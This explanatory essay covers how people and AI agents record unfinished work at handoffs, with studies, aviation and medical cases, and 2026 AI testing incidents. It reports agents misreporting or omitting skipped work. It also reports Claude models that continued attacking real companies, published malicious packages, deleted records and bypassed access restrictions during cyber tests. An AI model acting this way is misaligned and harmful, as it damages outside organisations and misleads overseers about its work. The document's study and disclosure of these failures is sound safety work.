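# Recording known gaps and unfinished work in AI agent handoffs and safety documentation

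## What a record of missing work says, and why silence is ambiguous

A gap record explicitly states something that its writer did not do, test or collect, or does not know. People write gap records when they hand unfinished work to a colleague or publish the results of incomplete tests. AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own now have reason to write them too, since a person or another AI system often picks up the work where they stop.

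Suppose a developer asks an AI agent to check the 100 files of a payments program for defects before release. The agent opens 50 of them, sees nothing wrong, and writes "no problems found". That is true of the files it opened. If the developer assumes it covers all 100, she will release the program with half its files unexamined, and she can't tell from the sentence that the agent skipped any. A line naming the 50 unopened files would be a gap record. The agent's coverage is the share of required items it examined, here 50%.

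### Agents, transcripts and handoffs

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that works through a task in many steps and chooses the steps itself. Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic use the word only for systems whose models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Willison's *Building effective agents* praises this definition for its clarity. The model acts through tool calls, but as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, it runs nothing itself. It issues a structured request, for instance to open a file, and other software carries it out and returns the result to the conversation.

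The transcript is the log of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. At the end of a task or step, the agent usually writes a work report, its own account of what it did and found. The work report can be wrong about the world. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that says it has booked a flight, when the database may or may not contain a reservation. The report can also be wrong about what the agent did, but the transcript is enough to check this, for example by comparing "I read every file" with the list of files the agent opened.

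An agent can use only the text in its context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* compares to working memory. In current Claude models the window holds up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words), and accuracy and recall degrade as it fills. When a task outgrows the window, the surrounding software can replace the earlier conversation with a summary (compaction), or clear the window and start a fresh agent with a written note on the state of the work and the next steps. Anthropic used such resets with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work too early as it approached what seemed to be its limit, and dropped them with Opus 4.5, which mostly did not do this.

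A reset of this kind is one form of handoff. In a handoff, one person or agent (the predecessor) passes unfinished work, along with any notes, to another (the successor). OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* uses the word more narrowly, for a transfer of control to a specialist agent, and contrasts this with an arrangement in which a manager agent consults specialists but remains responsible for the answer.

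An agent may also delegate part of a task to a subagent. In Anthropic's software, a subagent works in a fresh conversation and returns only its final message to the parent, so that it can search dozens of files without filling the parent's context window. But a parent relying on that message will not learn of a skipped file unless the message mentions it.

Developers also pass work on to the public. A model card, a format that dates from 2019, is a structured document that states a model's intended uses, test results and limits. A system card is a longer safety report that a developer publishes with a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time. Outside readers depend on the developer to tell them which tests nobody ran.

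### Four meanings of silence

A blank line or a missing topic in a safety report can mean four things. The team may have run a test and found nothing, run it and withheld the result, or not run it. Or nobody may know any longer whether the team ran it or what the result was.

Each of these cases calls for a different response. A negative result is evidence, as strong as the test behind it. A withheld result is evidence only for the people who have it, so the reader needs to find out who they are and whether they acted on it. An untested item leaves the reader as uncertain as before, so somebody should run the test. If nobody knows whether the test was run, it makes sense to check the old logs first, since repeating the test may be a waste.

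Medical databases have long had to distinguish between the reasons a value might be missing. HL7's *CodeSystem* (2019), from the health-data standards body Health Level Seven International, lists fifteen codes for why an expected value is missing from a record. "Not performed" means nobody carried out the test. "Masked" covers values unavailable for security or privacy reasons, and "unknown" applies where a value should exist but nobody knows it. Separate codes cover a question nobody asked, one the source could not answer, and one the source declined to answer. A negative result needs no code because it is a value and goes in the field. A November 2026 draft of HL7's *DataAbsentReason* (2022) keeps all fifteen codes.

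The standard warns that using the code "masked" may itself breach confidentiality, presumably because it reveals that there is something to hide. A developer with a worrying result on, say, biological weapons has a similar problem, but it can usually state that it ran the test without publishing the result.

Readers can't assume that whatever a report leaves out was not done, because agents' reports leave out most completed work as well as most skipped work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared reports with logs across 5,115 agent sessions. The median session contained 59 actions and the median report contained four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of what the agent had done. Much of this omission is unavoidable, since a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. But only 5.3% of the 20,641 claims in those reports stated that the agent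 had not done something.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a report can treat a gap. An admission discloses that the work is incomplete. An omission leaves the gap unmentioned without expressly claiming full coverage. An overclaim asserts work that the agent's own transcript shows it did not do. If an agent reads 50 of 100 files and reports "No problems found", that is an omission; "I read all 100 files and found no problems" would be an overclaim. Both count as misleading reports, and neither label requires judging the agent's intent. To apply the labels, the researchers used an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, and gave it a list of the files the agent had and had not touched.

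### Gaps the writer does not know of

An agent can directly record only the gaps it knows about. If it stops after 50 of 100 files, it can list the remaining 50. But if its search tool cut off the results without warning, the agent may assume they are complete and not know there is a gap to record.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) describes a harder case, in chains of agents that each work from the previous agent's note. Some rules of the task took several agents to work out. According to the paper, information went missing because the notes contained conclusions, and for most of the chain such a rule existed only as scattered observations. Each agent left these out because it did not know they mattered, so the next agent could not compare them with its own. For the same reason, an instruction to "list everything you left out" would not have helped much.

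In simpler cases, if the predecessor lists what it examined, someone else can compare that list with the task's requirements to find what was missed, whether or not the predecessor noticed the gap. This works only if a list of requirements exists. In the *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of the voluntary risk-management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), organisations likewise start by listing a system's risks, then select measurements and document the risks they will not or cannot measure. A risk that nobody listed will not appear in that documentation.

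The choice of unit also matters, because a record of "100 of 100 files" can be accurate even when the agent has left much of their content unread. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as touched if a single line unique to it had reached the agent's context window. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file by this lenient measure, the agent had read less than half of the lines.

### What a usable gap record contains

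"Some files not reviewed" is honest, but a successor can do little with it. A usable gap record identifies the item, why the predecessor left it, what depends on it, who owns it now, and how to close it. For the payments review, an invented example might run:

> The agent did not open files 51–100, which cover refunds and currency conversion, because the session hit its time limit. The release must wait until someone has read those files and then run the refund tests. The head of payments is responsible for this work.

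The record includes the reason work is missing because the reason affects what the successor can do. With more time, the successor can finish a review that ran out of time, but still can't run a test for which no tool exists. HL7 therefore has separate codes for a test that nobody performed and a value that the system could not support.

There is some experimental evidence on the other parts. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied simulated office tasks with a blocker, an unmet condition that forbids an action until somebody resolves it. In one example, a reviewer finds that a summary for an outside vendor lacks security approval, but the handoff note describes the approval as a formality. The next agent acknowledges that approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway. Sun and colleagues describe a blocker with four fields: the instruction to stop,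 the unmet condition, the person with authority to resolve it, and a safe fallback in the meantime.

One experiment tested 64 handoff notes, nearly all of them degraded, each in two versions of the successor's set-up. With the notes as they stood, successors recognised the blocker in 6.2% of runs and chose a forbidden action in 85.2%. With all four fields restored, recognition rose to 99.2% and forbidden actions fell to zero. The stop instruction mattered most. Restoring only the other three fields raised recognition to just 40.6%, whereas dropping any one of those three left it above 90%. In a related comparison, adding only the unmet condition to the note reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to 73.4%, while adding only the stop label reduced them to zero.

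This suggests that a record should name the missing item and also state what may not go ahead until someone closes the gap. But part of the stop label's advantage was built into the experiment, because the successors' baseline instructions treated explicit blockers as binding and caveats as non-binding. A person reading the same notes might also be more suspicious. The experiment didn't include a field for the reason. Leaving out the owner made little difference, but the experiment covered only the successor's next action, and an owner matters mostly later, when someone has to go back and finish the job.

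### What coverage is worth: an illustration

This example uses invented figures to quantify the value of knowing the coverage. Suppose the payments program contains at most one serious defect, which exists with probability p = 0.2 and is equally likely to be in any file. If the agent reads the file with the defect, it finds the defect with probability d = 0.9. The agent raises no false alarms, and coverage is c.

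The agent reports the defect only if it exists, lies in a file that the agent read, and catches the agent's attention, which has probability pcd. So the chance of a clean report is 1 − pcd. The chance that the defect exists and escapes is p(1 − cd). Dividing the second by the first, as Bayes' theorem requires, gives the chance that a defect remains after a clean report:

p(1 − cd) / (1 − pcd)

| Coverage | Chance of a clean report | Chance that a defect remains after one |
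|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 20.0% |
| 50% | 91.0% | 12.1% |
| 90% | 83.8% | 4.5% |
| 100% | 82.0% | 2.4% |

A developer underestimates the remaining risk by a factor of five if she assumes full coverage when the agent read only half the files. The middle column also shows that an agent is more likely to give a clean report the less it reads. If the developer considers full and half coverage equally likely beforehand, she should estimate the remaining risk at 7.5% after a clean report, which is too high if the agent read every file and too low if it read half.

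Listing the unread half in the record shows where the risk lies, though the total is still 12.1%. About 11.0 percentage points are in the unread files and 1.1 in the files the agent read. A successor with time for 50 files has a 9.9% chance of catching a defect by reading the unread ones, compared with 5.4% by picking 50 at random from the whole program, even if a second reading of a file is as effective as the first. Search teams use the same reasoning to look for sunken ships. When they search one patch of seabed and find nothing, the ship is a little more likely to be in each of the other patches.

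Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files that their agents reviewed. The agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. The model's d = 0.9 is therefore somewhat high, but its assumption that unread files yield nothing is nearly right. Its assumption that one file is enough to reveal a defect is weaker, because some of the planted defects showed up only to an agent that had read several files together. If finding a defect requires two files, an agent that reads a random half of the files will read both only about a quarter of the time, and the risk after a clean report rises from 12.1% to 16.2%.

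### Whether records are true, and whether they matter

All these calculations assume that the record is accurate and that the successor acts on it. The practical value of gap records depends on both, and the early measurements of whether people and agents record their gaps truthfully are discouraging. Smyth and colleagues classed 80.4% of reports on incomplete reviews as misleading.

The other is whether a record changes what the next party does. *Handoff Debt* (2026), a study of coding agents that take over interrupted tasks, found that notes with context help, though not reliably. A short note may give the general story but omit the exact warning or test command that the next edit needs. In one task, a structured note left it unclear whether anyone had validated the earlier work, and the successor failed, while successors with a free-form summary or the raw log solved the problem. In another,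 the structured note was the only version that worked. It identified the bug and the relevant test, and stated the uncertainty in the predecessor's partial fix.

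## Evidence from aviation, military safety and medicine

Aircraft mechanics and hospital staff had to pass unfinished work from shift to shift long before AI agents did. Accident investigators have reconstructed some of the failures almost minute by minute, and medical researchers have measured how patients fare when doctors hand over in a fixed format. In one air accident, nobody wrote the gap down where the next shift would see it, and in another, the gaps were written down but the customer still accepted the work as finished.

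### Flight 2574 and the blank work card

On 11 September 1991 Continental Express Flight 2574, an Embraer 120 commuter plane, broke up in the air near Eagle Lake, Texas, killing all 14 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) interviewed the airline's maintenance staff and, in *Britt Airways, Inc., d/b/a Continental Express Flight 2574 In-Flight Structural Breakup* (1992), traced the accident to work on the plane's tail the night before.

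The airline had scheduled two deice boots for replacement. These are rubber strips that break ice off the leading (front) edges of the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the top of the tail. To change a boot, mechanics have to remove the whole leading edge on that side, which is held on by about 47 screws from above and about as many from below.

The job belonged to the night shift, but the evening shift had an hour to spare and started it. Two mechanics worked on the right side. An inspector who had finished his own work volunteered to help, climbed on top of the tail and removed the upper screws on the right, then those on the left. The lower screws on the left were still in, so that leading edge stayed in place and looked normal from the hangar floor 20 feet below.

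At the 22:30 shift change, the night shift needed to know that the left leading edge was missing its upper screws. The airline's manual provided several ways to tell them. Mechanics were supposed to note unfinished work on the back of the job's work card, but the supervisor in charge of the plane had never handed out the cards. They were in a package for the night shift, and with so little time left he didn't think his mechanics needed them. The inspector wrote in the inspectors' log that he had helped the mechanics remove the deice boots. The entry was accurate, but it mentioned neither the screws nor the left side. The night inspector never saw it because he had come in early and read the log at about 22:05, before the entry was made.

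The spoken handover was no better. The evening shift had two supervisors, and the one in charge of the plane went home without briefing anybody on the night shift. The night supervisor asked the other evening supervisor, who was running a check on a different aircraft, whether work had started on the left side. The evening supervisor looked up at the tail and said "No." A night mechanic later asked him about the left boot. He replied that there probably wouldn't be time to change it that evening, but didn't say whether work on it had started.

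One evening mechanic seems to have tried to pass the information on. He told investigators that he had briefed a night mechanic, mentioned the top screws on the left, and given him the bag of removed screws. The night mechanic remembered a briefing but wasn't sure about the left side. He was not assigned to the plane, and said he had told a colleague what he knew. The colleague told investigators he did not recall this.

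So the night shift believed the left side was untouched. Their supervisor decided they had time to replace only one boot and sent the new left boot back to the stockroom. They moved the plane outside to make room for another and finished the right side with no light directed at it. An inspector climbed up to help and did not notice the empty holes on the left. One mechanic had about a dozen screws left over, but this didn't concern him because he had replaced many damaged screws with new ones.

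Before releasing the plane, the night supervisor also checked the back of the work card for the left boot to see whether anyone had started the job. It was blank, so he sent the plane to the gate for a 7:00 departure. The check was sensible, and it would have worked if the evening mechanics had had the card. But he had no way to tell whether the card was blank because nobody had done any work or because someone had worked without having the card to write on.

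The plane flew to Laredo that morning at no more than 216 knots and arrived safely. On the way back it was descending at 260 knots, still within its limits, when the airflow tore off the left leading edge. The nose pitched down violently and the plane broke up.

### Who was responsible for the missing handover

The NTSB found the airline's written procedures for shift changes adequate. It wrote of each of four members of the evening shift (both supervisors, the inspector and one of the mechanics) that the accident would most likely not have happened if he had handed over properly. It gave the probable cause as the failure of maintenance and inspection staff to follow procedures. The contributing causes it listed were management's failure to ensure compliance and the failure of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the airline's regulator, to notice.

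One Board member, John Lauber, dissented. He wanted the probable cause to begin with management's failure to establish a culture in which people followed the procedures. Mechanics, inspectors and supervisors had all departed from the manual on the same night, which suggested to him that this was normal practice. Investigators had also found that different employees departed from approved procedures in two earlier jobs on the same plane. In one, a mechanic balanced a control surface on homemade blocks because the proper equipment had apparently been misplaced. The airline had also never filled the lead mechanic and lead inspector posts described in its manual, so lines of supervision crossed. Lauber considered this confusion over supervision more directly responsible than any other single factor.

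The majority also held management partly responsible, so the disagreement was partly about whether to call management's part a cause or a contribution. Some evidence also went against Lauber on the unfilled posts. An FAA inspector told the investigators that supervisors had taken over the lead mechanic's duties and that the vacancy did not breach the manual. But Lauber's main argument is hard to dismiss. If the staff normally gave proper handovers, four people would be unlikely to fail to do so on the same evening.

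How often they normally did so is unknown. Lauber noted in the dissent that the investigators had cut short their review of the airline's maintenance records to accommodate an FAA inspection team, so the two earlier lapses might not have been the only ones. His note is itself a record of a known gap. The FAA team found very few safety deficiencies at the airline and none in its shift handovers. The NTSB thought that a thorough review of old handover records might have found some. It also pointed out that once a job is complete and signed off, an inspector who later audits the paperwork will not notice that a note about its unfinished state was never written.

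An independent inspection might still have saved the plane. The work cards for the boots were marked as requiring one, but the airline's staff did not believe this kind of job needed it. The night inspector signed for the work after a cursory walk around the tail. The NTSB concluded that the job should have had a full inspection. Even then, an inspector who had been told that only the right side had been worked on might not have looked closely at the left.

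### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 crew died. Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and run onto a very hot air duct in a part of the aircraft with no fire suppression system. The British government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate the wider causes. Much of his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), is about a document in which the danger should have been identified.

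That document was the aircraft's safety case, which was meant to identify, assess and mitigate potentially catastrophic hazards before they led to an accident. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases of the work, and a Ministry of Defence project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. According to the review's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The two groups overlapped, and hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot duct, was in both.

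Unlike the hangar staff in Houston, BAE Systems had recorded its gaps in its reports, often with a vague recommendation that somebody should do further work. But according to the review, the company gave its customer the misleading impression at the 2004 handover meetings that the task was complete and ready for signature, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open or unclassified. Haddon-Cave (2017) later said in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

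The customer could have found the gaps by reading the reports. The review found that the project team had not read them carefully, and that QinetiQ had sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical meeting and signed off the work without reading any of the reports. Recording a gap in the body of a long report is of little use if the people approving the work rely on the presentation.

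The project team did later go through the outstanding hazards, but on a basis that the review calls "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic". The team put H73 in the category "Tolerable", which closed the gap in the records but left the duct as dangerous as before.

The review concluded that if the safety case had been drawn up with proper skill, care and attention, the fire risks would have been identified and dealt with, and the aircraft would not have been lost. That judgement covers the safety case as a whole, so it doesn't establish how much the concealment mattered. An honest presentation in 2004 might not have been enough, since the project team misjudged the crucial hazard even when it eventually assessed it. If the team had heard that 40% of the hazards were still open, it might have refused to sign and sent the work back to the engineers, or it might have made the same misjudgement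 anyway.

There are reasons to fear the second. The review describes a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, which turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, the review's chapter on the Ministry of Defence, describes years of reorganisation and a target of cutting the logistics organisation's output costs by 20%. It finds that the project team's leaders gave the safety case less attention than they should have because they were preoccupied with savings. It treats these pressures as a significant causal factor, but not an excuse for the individuals. Here Haddon-Cave went further than the NTSB majority had in 1992 and came closer to Lauber's position.

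In a published response, BAE Systems acknowledged failings in how it had applied its internal processes, accepted full responsibility for them and apologised (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*). This admission is much milder than the review's finding of deliberate non-disclosure.

In his speech Haddon-Cave repeated his recommendation to rename safety cases "risk cases", because people who set out to show that an aircraft is safe tend to conclude that it is. He wanted them short and written in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Nobody at the Nimrod's home base had helped write its safety case, and few there knew that it existed. He also agreed with two safety researchers at the University of York, John McDermid and Tim Kelly, that a safety case should argue that the risks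 are controlled and indicate where work is still needed. Kelly's list of traps includes a diagram that claims all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated but refers to a hazard log where the situation is less straightforward. Much the same happened with the Nimrod, except that the false assurance was given in a meeting.

### I-PASS: handing over patients in a fixed format

Accident reports are a poor guide to the general benefit of better handovers, because investigators look only at cases that ended in disaster and already know the outcome when they decide which lapse mattered. The best-known attempt to measure the benefit comes from hospitals, where a doctor going off shift hands a list of patients to a colleague who may never have met them.

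I-PASS is a format for these handovers with five parts:

| Part | What the outgoing doctor covers |
|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is, and whether the incoming doctor should expect trouble |
| Patient summary | Why the patient is in hospital, what has happened so far and the current plan |
| Action list | What remains to be done, when, and by whom |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might go wrong, and what to do if it does |
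| Synthesis by receiver | The incoming doctor sums up what she has heard, asks questions and repeats the key actions |

The action list holds the unfinished work. The contingency plans cover things that nobody can know yet, such as the result of a blood test due back at midnight, and set out what to do for each possible result. The last part checks the receiver's understanding, and it is the part most clearly missing from both air accidents. A QinetiQ representative who had to sum up the open hazards aloud would almost certainly have known about them before signing.

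Amy Starmer and colleagues tested the format in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2014. They introduced it for trainee doctors on the children's wards of nine hospitals in the United States and Canada, along with training, observation by senior doctors and a standard written document. They compared six months before the change with six months after it, covering 10,740 admissions. Nurses searched the patients' records for possible errors, and physicians classified them without knowing which period each case came from.

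Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, meaning errors that harmed a patient, fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3. Handovers took about as long as before, roughly two and a half minutes per patient.

The main weakness is that all nine hospitals made the change, so there was no control group. Anything else that improved in the meantime, such as another safety campaign, would look like an effect of I-PASS. Harm that no doctor could have prevented stayed about the same (3.0 and 2.8 events per 100 admissions), which makes it less likely that the patients were simply healthier in the second period or that the nurses had become less thorough. It doesn't rule out the effect of another safety campaign, which would also have reduced only preventable harm. The drop in errors was statistically significant at only six of the nine hospitals.

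The study also can't separate the effect of the format from that of the training that came with it, or the effects of the format's parts from one another. It therefore doesn't show whether the action list alone prevents errors.

Later studies are mixed. *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer and colleagues, 2023) covered 32 hospitals and several medical specialties. Handover-related adverse events fell by 47%, but the study was another before-and-after comparison and relied on the trainee doctors' own reports.

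Randomised trials have been less encouraging. Facundo Jorro-Barón and colleagues tested I-PASS in six children's intensive care units in Argentina (*Handoff improvement and adverse event reduction programme implementation in paediatric intensive care units in Argentina*, 2021). The units switched to the new format one after another in random order, so the researchers could compare units that had switched with units that had not during the same period. Doctors included more of the required items in their handovers, but the rate of preventable adverse events did not change. The trial was small, and its margin of error includes a reduction of about a quarter, so it does not refute the 2014 result. In an American trial with a similar design, by Brianna Parent and colleagues (2018), intensive care staff were less often unprepared for their shift after a structured handover, but patients spent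 just as long in the unit and on ventilators.

A fixed format, with training, probably gets people to hand over more of the information they should. This plausibly reduces harm to patients, but most of the evidence for that comes from studies with weaker designs.

### What happens to gaps that programmers write down

Programmers often record unfinished work in code comments, such as "TODO: handle refunds in other currencies" or "temporary hack, fix before release". Software researchers call this self-admitted technical debt. It is "debt" because a shortcut taken now makes later work harder, and "self-admitted" because the programmer has acknowledged it in writing. The comments sit next to the code they describe, and developers usually keep every version of a project, so researchers can trace each comment from when it was added until it was removed.

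*An Exploratory Study on Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (Aniket Potdar and Emad Shihab, 2014) was the first study of shortcuts that developers admit to in code comments. In four large open-source projects, developers removed between 26.3% and 63.5% of these shortcuts, depending on the project. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (Gabriele Bavota and Barbara Russo, 2016) covered 159 projects. The comments survived for more than 1,000 commits (saved changes to the code) on average, and their number grew as the projects aged because developers added new shortcuts without fixing the old ones.

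*An Empirical Study on the Removal of Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (Everton Maldonado and colleagues, 2017) reports a more favourable figure. In the five Java projects it covered, about three quarters of the comments admitting technical debt eventually disappeared. The median time to removal ranged from 18 to 172 days across the projects.

But a comment can disappear without anyone doing the work it describes. Fiorella Zampetti, Alexander Serebrenik and Massimiliano Di Penta studied the same five projects in *Was Self-Admitted Technical Debt Removal a Real Removal?* (2018) and found that between 20% and 50% of the removals happened by accident, when a developer deleted the whole method or class that contained the comment. If the two studies are combined very roughly, developers may have deliberately dealt with between 37% and 60% of the gaps they had written down. Deleting the code does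 sometimes solve the problem, because a function that no longer exists doesn't need to be fixed.

Maldonado and colleagues also found that most removed comments were removed by the person who had written them. An author who returns to her own TODO may remember what she meant and why it was urgent, but anyone else has only the comment. Similarly, an AI agent that takes over from another usually has only the notes.

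None of these studies can show whether writing the comment helped. Researchers would also need to know how often programmers later fix the shortcuts they never mentioned, which are much harder to find.

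## Unrecorded and recorded gaps in the AI testing incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. At Anthropic, nobody had properly checked that the test environment was offline or recorded that the check was missing. OpenAI let outside researchers investigate its incident, who published a detailed account of what they had been unable to examine.

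### A false statement in the prompt

Anthropic regularly measures how well its Claude models can hack. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Partner companies build some of these exercises, and a partner called Irregular built the ones that went wrong. In those exercises, Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that the environment was a simulation and that it had no internet access. Anthropic did not limit where Claude could look for the flag.

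The claim about internet access was false. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding between the two companies and a misconfiguration had left the machines online without either company knowing. The prompt described how the designers meant the environment to work, but it read as if they had tested it. The evening supervisor at Continental Express made a similar mistake about the left side of the tail.

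Anthropic has since said that the two companies could have exposed the error by validating every path to the internet before the tests began, monitoring the logs while the tests ran, and reading the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly afterwards. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it added that it had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but had generally run only automated reviews on a sample of transcripts after the fact. It had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, which failed. Someone watching would have had time to intervene, since the model worked for about 10 to 34 hours in each of the runs that went wrong.

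Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July:

| Model | What it did | What it did on seeing signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of the company's data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and carried on |
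| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure | Reasoned that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, then concluded that it was still in a simulation |
| An internal research model (one run) | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

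The earliest of these three incidents happened in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and found all three the next day. At least one had therefore gone unnoticed for about three months. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion.

### Why the July review missed a fourth incident

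On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic found out in August, about seven months later. If it had caught the incident in January, it might have discovered the open connection before the other three incidents happened.

The July review covered 141,006 test runs but did not report the fourth incident, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains why. Because there were so many transcripts and the company wanted to disclose quickly, it relied on an agentic search, in which AI agents look for the relevant material. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. Staff came across them in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that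 evaluates AI models, and a scan of that set revealed the incident. Anthropic ran its much larger scan only after this, and that scan confirmed the discovery.

| | July review | Later scan |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 141,006 runs | About 481 million transcripts |
| Material | Cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet | All transcripts from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, many other tests, training environments, subagent logs and more |
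| Method | Agentic search | A first pass for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, then a review by Claude of the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged |
| Result | Three incidents | The same three and the January incident, and no others of similar or worse severity |

Neither total measures coverage. To judge how thorough a review of 141,006 runs was, a reader also needs to know how many runs had internet access altogether. Incidents this rare are easy to miss. If four incidents are scattered at random among the relevant runs, a review that covers 90% of those runs has a 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, chance of missing at least one.

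In July, Anthropic described the 141,006 runs as those "where Claude could have obtained internet access". In September it described them as runs in which it "believed" Claude could have done so. The July wording doesn't indicate that the list might be incomplete. Anthropic promised to update the post if any details changed, but it didn't mention that AI agents had done the searching. It could have recorded the gap by adding one sentence: "AI agents selected these runs, and we have not compared their selection with a full list of our tests."

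The reported details of the incidents changed too. In September, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, neither of which the company had mentioned in July.

The larger scan is better evidence, though it isn't conclusive. Its first pass set aside about 98% of the transcripts, which seems reasonable because a model that reaches a real website will normally leave an address in its log. The scan also found all four known incidents again. But a scan that catches only 80% of incidents would do that about 41% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.

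Anthropic's conclusion also applied only to cases of "similar or worse severity", so it did not rule out milder ones. A month later, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) described some. For example, Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and had worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic told readers that it had withheld the organisations' names and some of the details, at the organisations' request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

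The September report also contains two such gap records. Anthropic said that it had not yet investigated the January incident as deeply as the others, because it had found the incident much later and because the model was an early version of an older one trained on a different mix of tasks. It said that METR would investigate the incident. Anthropic also said that the report did not cover an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had reported from its own tests of Mythos 5, and that it planned to assess those transcripts. Six weeks later, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In nine of the institute's 43 runs, the model had taken actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations.

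### Instructions instead of assertions

Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to phrase boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). A claim helps only if it is true, and a false one can make matters worse because it gives the model a reason to treat every website it reaches as part of the exercise. An instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open, and the model can then take a working connection as a sign that something has gone wrong.

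Anthropic asks for other practices besides the wording. The prompt should state which targets and actions are in scope. Testers should verify the network configuration before every evaluation and confirm that the exercise has a solution, since agents faced with an impossible task tend to look for other ways to complete it. During the test, a monitor should check the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic against the stated scope. If the model goes beyond that scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise.

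Later experiments suggest that clear boundaries help with some models. When Anthropic restarted Opus 4.7 from points in its original transcripts and added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. Mythos 5 was harder to deter. In a simulated exercise built by Anthropic, where the only solution lay outside the stated scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these numbers because, before doing anything harmful, the models correctly stated that the environment was simulated.

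A better-worded prompt also doesn't help the testers find out whether the environment is offline. If they haven't checked, they could record the gap in the prompt itself by stating that the environment is supposed to be offline, that nobody has tested this, and that the model should stop and report any connection it finds.

### From operational failure to misalignment

In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, a fault in the model's own behavior. It argued that its models had been wrong about where they were, arguably with good reason. It also took some encouragement from the research model, the newest of the three, which had stopped without prompting, but warned that three isolated cases were not a controlled comparison.

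The main evidence for this reading was the models' chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. By 31 August, Anthropic described the incidents as both a security failure and an alignment problem. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed, and attributed this partly to wanting to disclose quickly.

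By then its researchers had also restarted Mythos 5 from points in its transcript and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed individual tool results to fresh copies of the model without the preceding history, and these copies were much more likely than the original to recognise a real system.

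Anthropic concluded that the incidents involved recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on. The research model continued the attack in most of the re-runs, so its earlier decision to stop now looked partly like luck.

The operational explanation was incomplete but not wrong. Anthropic still believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. But the open connection doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company it had recognised as real.

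The later analysis also exposed a gap in Anthropic's testing. Before these incidents, the company had never given a model a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within its scope and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has since added such a test and says that other gaps probably remain.

### What the investigators of the OpenAI incident could not examine

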